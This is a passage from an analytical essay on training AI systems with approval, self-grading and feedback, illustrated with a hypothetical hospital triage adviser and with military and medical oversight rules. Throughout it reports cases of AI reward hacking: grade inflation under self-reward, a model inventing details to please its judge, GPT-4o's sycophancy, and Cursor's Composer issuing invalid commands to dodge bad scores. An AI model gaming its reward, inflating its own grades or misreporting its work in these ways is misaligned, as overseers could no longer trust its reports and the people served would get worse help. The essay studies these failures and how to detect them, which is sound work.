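Letting the feedback model reason step by step made its judgments more accurate but far too confident, with probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without the limit, the trained model's responses became more extreme. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the reward scores of two answers, compared with only 0.4 for a probability of 60%.

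In the final tests, crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never dodged a question. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the human-trained models had learned from older labels by workers who often rewarded evasive answers, while the testers were told to prefer answers that explained their objections.

Too much training also led the model to game its reward. It became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests. These phrases were harmless but didn't improve the answers.

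Bai and colleagues found that the written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful, so a system can improve its answer even when it describes the problem poorly. With large models, skipping the criticism made little difference.

### A model that supplies its own reward

Constitutional AI keeps the judge fixed, but *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses one model as both writer and judge, so the judge changes during training. The researchers started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model had generated the grades itself, but they kept only those that ranked answers the same way people had.

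In each round, the model writes four answers to each new request and grades every answer out of 5 three times. The software averages the grades, pairs the answer with the highest average with the one with the lowest, and drops the other two. Training makes the higher-graded answer in each pair more likely and the lower-graded one less likely. The updated model then writes and grades the next batch.

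Yuan and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, using GPT-4 as the judge. The model won 9.9% of comparisons before any self-rewarded training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers. The researchers also found improvement when they voted blind on 50 requests, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had an interest in the result. Accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 57.5% to 53.1%.

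The model also became a better judge. When it compared two answers, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time without the grading examples and 78.7% with them. The two rounds of self-rewarded training raised this to 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the grading examples, which were filtered using human rankings, and only three points came from the model's own judgments. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety tests and left open whether their method leads the model to game its reward.

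These gains were measured in an older generation of models. Later research keeps the basic idea but changes what the judge examines. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly at mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that scores a model's answer on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities, while a separate reward model scores the model's report on itself.

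### Where the extra knowledge could come from

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own opinion. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a very simple judge, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y)$$

Here $\pi_t(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ in round $t$. The training target is to change the log-odds between any two responses by the difference in their rewards. If training meets that target exactly, the new probabilities are the squares of the old ones, rescaled to add up to 1:

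$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)^2}{\sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')^2}$$

Suppose the triage adviser is choosing between two levels and gives the right one a probability of 60%. This rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. If the probability starts at 40%, it falls to 31% and then 16%. The method makes the adviser more decisive, which helps only where the answer it already rates most likely is right.

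A judge that reads a finished answer, like Yuan and colleagues', may do better than this because spotting a flaw can be easier than avoiding one. But it still has no access to information missing from the chart.

### Graders that favour their own writing

A model may also rate its own work too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summary with one by a person or another model, without labels, and chose the better one. It judged every pair in both orders. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its own summary, where 0.5 means no preference.

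| Grader | One-sentence summaries | Summaries of three or four lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 strongly favoured its own summaries, but GPT-3.5 did so on only one set of articles. Llama 2 appeared impartial only because its choices hardly depended on the text. They changed in 89% of cases when the order of the summaries was reversed, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

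These scores don't prove bias, because there are no human ratings of which summaries were better, and GPT-4 may have written good ones. But there is indirect evidence of bias. When two models judged the same pairs, their scores for their own summaries added up to more than 1, so on some pairs each model preferred its own summary, and at least one of them must have been wrong.

Labels also affected the scores. When the researchers labelled each one-sentence summary with its author, GPT-4's score for its own was 0.73. When they swapped the labels, the score fell to 0.32, so GPT-4 favoured the other author's summary when it was labelled as GPT-4's. On the longer summaries, swapping the labels lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89. Hiding the author's name would therefore help in some cases, but not where the model favours the style of the text itself.

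Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. After they trained GPT-3.5 on 500 one-sentence examples to recognise its own summaries, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90.

A simpler explanation for this result is that training taught GPT-3.5 one way of choosing between two summaries, which it then used whatever the question was. This is apparently what happened when the researchers also trained it to pick the longer of two summaries. After training on the longer set, its scores on that set fell to 0.17 for recognising its own work and 0.19 for preferring it. Training on recognition could have had the same effect, so the link between recognising and preferring is weaker evidence than it looks.

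### Essay scores that rise while the essays do not

A model can inflate its own scores even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge for 23 personal essays from students' college applications. In each round, the judge scored the essay out of 10 under a written rubric and suggested improvements, and the author revised it. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities scored all the versions under the same rubric. Three readers scored each version, and no reader saw more than one version of the same essay.

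With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers' and levelled off, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving by both sets of scores. The readers found that style, depth and detail stopped improving after the first round or got worse.

One of the published essays shows how this can happen. The judge asked for more personal examples, and the next draft included a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer who had "learned to dance in the rain". The model had evidently made her up, but the judge praised the addition and raised the essay's depth score from 9 to 10. A triage adviser that graded its own explanations could also learn to add reassuring details that nobody had recorded.

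Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to another copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Using a language model as the judge therefore did not by itself cause the gap between model and human scores. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. A smaller gap may have remained, since each version of the experiment had only 23 essays, but the result suggests an easy precaution, which is to show the judge the work without the conversation that produced it.

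GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human scores for its essays rose in later rounds. Pan and colleagues say that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### When the grade becomes the reward

In these essay experiments, a high score did not change the model. Training on the score adds a direct incentive to inflate it. Africa and Ting (2025) tested the effect of this incentive in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading is reward tampering in which a system manipulates the measurement of its success instead of succeeding. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves.

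Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models had to tell whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news story in one sentence. There were three conditions:

- *Control*: the model gave an answer, and the reward was its true score.
- *Honest*: the model gave an answer and graded it, but the reward was still the true score.
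- *Selfgrade*: the model gave an answer and graded it, and the grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade controlled the reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it was not. With its own grades as the reward, Llama earned about 0.95 on summaries, while its true score was about 0.05. The version trained on true scores reached a true score of about 0.20.

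Some of the 0.55 may be an artefact of the scoring. A summary's true score measures how many words it shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores badly, and a model that gave it 0.7 would count as inflating its grade. The extra 0.37 in the Selfgrade condition is better evidence of inflation, because both conditions used the same measure.

Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20 with self-grades as the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks, because honest work on them is less certain to be rewarded. Mistral still got 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades, so a system can tamper with its reward and keep doing the task fairly well, which would make the tampering harder to notice.

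### Leniency pays the triage adviser better

The triage adviser would have the same incentive. Suppose it recommends a level and then grades the recommendation 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and that grade is its reward. Let $p$ be the share of its decisions that are right and $\ell$ the share of its mistakes that it grades as right. Assuming it never marks down a right decision, its average reward is

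$$p + (1-p)\,\ell$$

| The adviser's behaviour | Right decisions | Mistakes graded as right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts out honest | 70% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Makes a third fewer mistakes | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Excuses half its mistakes | 70% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Excuses all its mistakes | 70% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Excuses all its mistakes and gets careless | 50% | 100% | 1.00 |

The adviser gets more reward by excusing half its mistakes than by avoiding a third of them. Excusing mistakes is also far easier to learn, because the adviser only has to write a different grade. To make better decisions, it has to learn to distinguish patients it currently confuses.

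Leniency also weakens the incentive to improve. When an honest adviser goes from 70% to 80% right, its average reward rises by 0.10. The same improvement adds only 0.05 for an adviser that excuses half its mistakes, and nothing for one that excuses them all. If the hospital subtracted even a small amount from the reward for each extra question to the patient, the fully lenient adviser would learn to stop asking extra questions.

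Africa and Ting prove a general version of this point. If honest work earns at most $r$ per step, with $r$ below 1, and the system can always give itself a perfect grade, then doing so beats honest work by at least $1-r$, however much the system values future rewards.

When a model's grade for its own answer doesn't affect its reward, the model has no incentive to inflate the grade, but it also has no incentive to make it accurate. In the Honest condition, a model received the same reward for an answer whether it graded that answer 0.2 or 0.9. To grade accurately, a model needs a separate reward for accuracy and some access to what it did.

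### Whether models can report their internal states

A model's report about its own reasoning is hard to check because researchers usually don't know what the true report would be. Anthropic's 2025 experiments, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), solved this by adding a known pattern to the model's internal activity while it was working. The researchers first identified a pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters. They told the model that a pattern might be added and asked whether it noticed anything. On control trials they added nothing.

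Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes detect that the researchers had planted a concept and then name it, and other models did so less often. In the capital-letters example, it reported an intrusion before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. This suggests that the report was based on its internal activity, not on rereading its own words.

The same reply described the planted thought as "overly intense", which the researchers say may be an embellishment prompted by the wording of the question. So a report can be right about the main fact and still contain invented details. A doctor reading such a report from the adviser could not tell which parts to believe.

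*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up paper, used a prompt telling the model that half the trials were controls, in which no thought was planted. Controls matter because a model that always claims to notice something would detect every planted thought. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model reports a planted thought in 20% of the trials that have one and 1% of the controls. Its reports would be right 95% of the time, but a trial without a report would still have a 45% chance of containing a planted thought, down only slightly from 50%.

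If the adviser reported that the doctor's note had swayed it, somebody at the hospital could review the decision. But in most cases it would report nothing wrong, and the hospital would be relying on that, which would be poor reassurance with a detection rate like this one. A planted word is also much simpler to report than the reasons for a decision about a patient.

Models may be better at describing how they generally behave. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) tested whether such models describe themselves accurately. In one test, researchers told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, then recorded which language it used.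 They varied which language went with which label and collected 500 answers.

This test is clever because answering in German isn't harmful, so a general tendency to write harmful things wouldn't produce the result. According to the title, the models' self-descriptions changed again after further training had corrected their behaviour. Such a test might warn a hospital that its adviser's behaviour had changed, but it would not identify which patients had received bad advice, or why.

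### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's confessions method gives self-reports a reward of their own. After the model answers the user, it receives an instruction to write a report listing everything the answer was supposed to do, whether it did each one, and any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. Admitting a broken rule raises the reward for the report without lowering the reward for the answer.

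In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. These labels could mislead a judge that didn't count the words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

The reward for decisions must not depend on the machine's grade of itself, and the reward for accurate grades must not train the decisions. Suppose a hospital rewarded its adviser for accurate grades with the score $1-(g-o)^2$, where $g$ is the adviser's grade and $o$ is 1 if the decision proves right and 0 if it proves wrong. For a decision with a 70% chance of being right, a grade of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average and a grade of 1 scores 0.70, so the adviser does better by grading honestly. But if this score also trained the decisions, the adviser could guarantee a perfect score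 of 1 by making a decision it knew was wrong and grading it 0. OpenAI avoids this problem by applying the honesty reward only to the model's self-report.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI defines it, this appears to be a share of all responses, not just of those that broke instructions. If so, the model failed to admit about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half its responses, but 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. The announcement doesn't give the average rate of misbehaviour or of false confessions, so the 4.4% figure alone isn't enough to judge how far to trust a report of no violations.

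Another experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. As training went on, this judge rated the model's answers as increasingly accurate, while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. The confessions had an equally weak judge, yet they became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI argues that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the judge. If so, honest reports can hold up despite some flaws in the grader, whereas a simple grade out of 1 did not in Africa and Ting's experiment.

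The explanation fits cases where a model can detect that it has cheated. When the model failed to confess, usually the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't detected its mistake. Many of the triage adviser's mistakes would go unconfessed for the same reasons. An adviser that missed a heart attack because the chart omitted jaw pain would honestly report that it had followed its instructions. So would one that had learned the doctors' low estimates of patients who don't complain, unless its instructions explicitly forbade using them.

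How people use confessions can also affect whether models confess. If a hospital always chose the version of the adviser that confessed least, it would favour silence even though no single confession lowered a reward. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their own grades to influence whether people deploy them. OpenAI calls its method a proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour without preventing it, and has not yet tried it in large-scale training.

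### Graders, principles and outside checks

A hospital could also have someone or something else do the grading. The main options fail in different places.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A separate grader | The adviser raising its reward by writing itself a better grade | Gaps in the record, and biases from similar training |
| Fixed written principles | The standard loosening as training goes on | Cases the principles leave out, and misreadings that the adviser and grader share |
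| Random outside checks | The adviser being careful only when it expects a check | Prejudices of the people who check, and outcomes nobody records |

A separate grader works best if it differs from the adviser. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for grading and never using it in the systems under test. It adds that this may not remove the bias entirely, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. An adviser optimised for long enough against any fixed grader can also learn to exploit the grader's errors, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

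Suppose the adviser is wrong about 20 patients in 100, and a separate grader misses 30% of mistakes. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the adviser's, the grader misses six of the 20 mistakes. But if ten of the mistakes come from information missing from the chart, the grader misses all of those and three of the other ten, for a total of 13. A second grader reading the same chart could at best reduce that to ten.

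Fixed principles have the advantage that anyone can read and dispute them, but they don't guarantee accurate grades. Pan and colleagues' judge used a fixed rubric and still inflated its scores, except on grammar and punctuation, where the rubric was specific. A triage principle such as "repeat the vital signs of anyone who has waited an hour" should therefore be safer to grade against than "treat every patient fairly", although the vague principle covers more of what matters.

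Outside checks can reveal mistakes that no one would find by reading the chart. If the hospital followed up a random 5% of patients, it would expect to find six or seven of the 130 mistakes the grader misses per 1,000 patients. Over a few months, that would be enough to estimate how often the grader fails, but most individual mistakes would still go undetected.

Checks need consequences if the adviser's own grade still sets the reward. Suppose someone checks a proportion $q$ of decisions and replaces any false grade with the true one. Grading a mistake as right then earns $1-q$ on average, and admitting it earns 0, so leniency still pays unless someone checks every decision. If each false grade that a check exposes costs the adviser a penalty of $F$ points, honesty pays once

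$$q > \frac{1}{1+F}$$

With a penalty of 9 points, the hospital would have to check more than one decision in ten. The penalty works only on mistakes that the adviser can recognise. It also depends on the checkers being right, which is more likely if they know the patient's outcome and choose a level before reading the adviser's explanation.

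## Evidence from deployed systems and from organisations

No public document describes a hospital or military system that learns ethical choices from its supervisors while in use. The Shanghai emergency departments use triage software, but the survey there covered nurses' willingness to use it, not whether it learns from them. Arkin's ethical adaptor has run only in a simulator, and In the Moment set its AI's priorities with written instructions. A classified system could exist, and so could a medical product whose maker retrains it on doctors' ratings without saying so. The closest evidence comes from consumer products that companies have retrained on users' feedback, and from people whose superiors or patients judge them.

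### Updating a medical device

Anyone building such a system for an American hospital would probably have to deal with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. When software learns, the FDA authorises one version and the manufacturer later wants to sell another. The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in final form in August 2025.

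According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the manufacturer states in the plan which modifications it will make to the device and how it will assess them. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*), though some modifications still require one. The guidance contains only recommendations and creates no legally enforceable duties.

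If the FDA treated the triage adviser as a device, the manufacturer could write a plan to retrain it every three months on new ratings, test each version on a fixed set of cases and release only the versions that pass. A plan for an adviser that changed after every rating would be much harder to write, because nobody could test each version before using it for a patient. Such plans therefore seem to favour learning in batches.

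How much a plan protects patients depends on what the test measures. If it measures agreement with the doctors whose ratings trained the adviser, a version that has learned their prejudices will pass. The protection also depends on which earlier version each update is compared with. Suppose the adviser undertriages 5% of patients when the FDA authorises it, and the plan allows each new version to do up to half a percentage point worse than the one before. After eight updates, it could undertriage 9% of patients without failing a test. If the plan compared every version with the original, with the same margin, the rate could never exceed 5.5%.

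### Updating an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which was first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into use.

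A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the scope of the earlier review. The clause doesn't quantify "substantially", so somebody would have to decide how much a weapon may learn from its commander before it needs approval again. But the modified weapon is compared with the version that officials approved, so small changes can add up to a substantial one.

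The directive also requires the armed services to test any change they make after a weapon's first operational tests. A Department of Defense guidebook for testers (2025) similarly calls for ongoing evaluation because developers refine machine-learning models continuously. Such testing is hard to combine with constant learning. If a weapon changed after every daily mission and a proper test took two weeks, the weapon in use would be fourteen versions ahead of the one just tested. In practice the services would have to let the weapon learn only between tests, which resembles Arkin, Wagner and Duncan's rule that changes take effect between missions.

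Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are certain supervised defences that shoot at incoming objects to protect bases, ships and vehicles. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from the law and policy site Just Security, points out that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. The directive applies only to weapons, so it may leave out software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Without such a change, a program could learn which targets to propose from the ones a commander accepts, and might never need senior review.

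This gap may be growing. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

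The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public, and in late September Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* still cited the January 2023 version. The article, drawing on the *Washington Post*, also reports that American and Russian diplomats had removed from a draft United Nations agreement a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. Predictability would be especially hard to achieve in a weapon that kept learning from its commanders.

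### Testing weapons for ethical conduct

A commander's high ratings of a weapon can't show whether it complies with the laws of war, so compliance needs a separate test. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to provide one by developing benchmarks. It does not develop weapons or algorithms for them.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out the method. Contractors start from the Pentagon's five principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle down into measurable behaviour, within the limits of humanitarian law, military doctrine and the rules of engagement. They also build simulated battlefields where they can vary a scenario, such as an aircraft searching for a ground target. The benchmark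 then scores how ethically difficult the scenario is and how well a given piece of software handles it.

An army could use a test like this to notice drift that doesn't show up in ratings. If commanders' approval of a weapon rose from 70% to 90% over a year while its score in scenarios with civilians nearby fell, the army would have reason to think the weapon was learning to do what commanders liked.

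But ASIMOV does not completely separate ethical conduct from approval, because DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key facet of the programme. How a benchmark ranks weapons can depend on how it combines obedience with lawfulness. Suppose ten of every 100 orders to strike are unlawful. A weapon that carries out all 100 scores 100 for obedience and 90 for lawfulness. A weapon that refuses the ten scores 90 for obedience and 100 for lawfulness. An equal average gives both weapons 95, so an army that chose by the average would have no reason to prefer the one that refuses. A benchmark that failed any weapon for an unlawful strike would fail only the first.

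DARPA's plan for judging the benchmarks has a similar problem. In the first phase, the benchmarks have to cover as many scenarios and algorithms as possible ("coverage") and respond sensibly to slight changes in a scenario ("repeatability"). In the second, they have to keep 90% of that coverage with as few dimensions as possible ("compactness"). These properties are useful, but a benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would cover every scenario and algorithm, and its scores would never change. People have to judge whether the scores are ethically right, and DARPA planned for a review by an advisory group on ethics and law, whose members, unlike a commander, would have no mission to complete.

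A simulated battlefield also can't show some of the qualities that DARPA lists. Its example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, and an evaluator would have to check that from the developers' records.

Few results are public so far. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, among them Lockheed Martin, the University of New South Wales and Kitware, which also worked on In the Moment. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA planned 24 months of work, ending with public tools. The programme's page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, describes these aims but lists no finished benchmark and no scores.

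### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a deployed system trained partly on approval happened in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

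OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of each user.

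Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and an A/B test with a small number of users generally looked good. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their worries were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and its Model Spec discourages sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' unease because users liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

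The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its advice has improved.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI caught the problem quickly, partly because gushing praise is visible in a single conversation. If a triage adviser started to underestimate the urgency of patients who don't complain, each recommendation would look normal and the pattern would appear only across many patients.

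OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

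The second promise matters most here, because it lets a tester's judgment overrule the approval of thousands of users. OpenAI also planned to change the reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says the company would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret having been flattered. But long-term satisfaction is still approval, and someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may stay satisfied for years. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system that optimises over a longer period can also earn more reward by changing the person who rates it.

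### What OpenAI's account establishes about cause

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, published a few days later, is more cautious. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

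Changes that are harmless individually can do harm together. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time before training, the old reward scores correction one point above agreement, and the thumbs signal and one other change each reduce that lead by 0.6. Shapira and colleagues' model of training, with a strength of $\beta = 2$, gives the following results.

| Reward used in training | Lead of correction over agreement | Agreement after training |
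|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 1.0 | 5% |
| With either change | 0.4 | 16% |
| With both changes | −0.2 | 39% |

With these invented numbers, either change alone still leaves the model less sycophantic than it was before training, so testing each change separately could falsely reassure a developer.

OpenAI's account establishes that the company added the thumbs signal, that users liked the resulting model in tests, and that the released model was then sycophantic enough for OpenAI to withdraw it. It doesn't establish whether the signal would have caused this by itself, or how much it contributed. Training the same update again without the signal and comparing the two models would test this, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. It also doesn't report how often the old and new versions agreed with people who were wrong.

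The explanation is still plausible, since people in the experiments on flattering advice gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their conduct. OpenAI also had little to gain from admitting that it had overridden its own testers. The main difference from a hospital is that ChatGPT's users were mostly rating advice to themselves and were not accountable to anyone for their ratings, whereas a doctor is accountable for the patient.

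### Products retrained on live feedback

OpenAI collected feedback and released a new model some time later. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a much shorter cycle. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company retrains the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward depends on whether users accept or reject the suggestions, and Cursor releases new versions throughout the day so that the feedback always concerns a recent model.

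The feature can also stay silent, and the reward determines when it should. Suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one costs 1 point and silence earns nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion is worth making when

$$3p - (1-p) > 0$$

which means when $p$ is above 25%. A designer who wants fewer interruptions can raise the penalty for rejection. This works well for code because a bad suggestion mostly wastes the programmer's time. It would be a strange rule for triage, where the warnings that doctors are most likely to reject may include the ones they most need.

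Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) reports two ways in which Composer, a coding agent, gamed its reward. Composer works by issuing commands, for instance to open or edit a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, and so avoided a bad score. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but not code it never wrote. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

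The triage adviser could learn the first trick if a hospital left incomplete forms out of the training data. If the adviser has a 40% chance of a good rating (+1) and a 60% chance of a bad one (−1) for a confusing patient, a recommendation is worth −0.2 on average, while a form with a missing field is worth 0. The adviser would therefore learn to leave a field blank for the patients who most needed a second opinion. The second trick, asking a question, is harder to judge because it is often the right thing to do with a confusing patient.

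These are a company's reports about its own product. They haven't been independently checked, and they concern code, not ethics, but they are still good evidence that live feedback doesn't prevent gaming. Cursor could find the problem because it monitored the model's behaviour as well as its rewards. AI systems have also focused on the score itself outside products. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

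### False reports in the US Army

People also learn what earns approval. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College concluded from discussions with officers that officers commonly certify training and paperwork their units have not completed. The Army requires more than anyone has time to do and expects reports of full compliance, so officers sign. Many don't regard this as lying, and Wong and Gerras say they have become ethically numb.

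Such a system rewards false reporting. Suppose the Army requires 60 hours of training in a month that has room for 40. One officer runs the 40 most useful hours and reports 67% completion. Another runs 20 hours and falsely reports 100%. If superiors go by the reports, the second officer looks better, and the first learns to report all 60 hours next month. Once everyone reports 100%, superiors can no longer use the reports to tell a well-trained unit from a neglected one.

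Prendergast's yes men slant their reports towards what the boss believes, but here the superior may know that the report can't be true and accept it because he has to send a clean one to his own superior. Informing the supervisor better would not be enough to fix this. Demanding less might be, and Wong and Gerras recommend that the Army do so.

Discussions with officers can show that a practice exists and how people justify it, but not how often it happens. There was also no comparison with units that had fewer requirements, so overload is a convincing but untested explanation. The analogy with a machine is loose, because an officer knows that the form is false, can be ashamed of it and can refuse to sign, none of which is necessarily true of a trained system.

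For a military system the connection is more direct than an analogy, because commanders would often judge a machine's decisions from soldiers' reports. Arkin's adaptor takes its count of civilian deaths partly from troops on the ground. If those troops have learned that their superiors prefer low counts, they will give the machine low counts too, and its guilt value will stay low.

### Satisfied patients

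In medicine, higher patient approval has been associated with at least one worse outcome. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton and colleagues (2012) used a national survey in which American adults rated their doctors' communication and their health care overall, then tracked what happened to them. The most satisfied patients went to emergency departments less often than the least satisfied, but they were more likely to be admitted to hospital, spent more on health care and prescription drugs, and were more likely to die during the follow-up.

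One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests, drugs and admissions that the patients don't need, some of which do harm. If so, a system trained on patients' ratings would learn to agree to them too.

Another is that illness causes both the satisfaction and the deaths. Very sick patients see their doctors often, may get more attention and have more reason to be grateful. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for this with information on health, chronic diseases and earlier use of care, but a survey records such things roughly, and a small difference that it misses can matter a good deal. Suppose that frail people have a 20% chance of dying during the study and everyone else has a 2% chance, and that satisfaction has no effect on anyone. If 15% of the most satisfied patients are frail and 10% of the least satisfied, the death rates are

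$$0.15 \times 20\% + 0.85 \times 2\% = 4.7\%$$

$$0.10 \times 20\% + 0.90 \times 2\% = 3.8\%$$

The satisfied group then has 24% more deaths, none of them caused by satisfaction. The study therefore shows that high ratings do not guarantee good outcomes, but it does not show that pleasing patients causes deaths.

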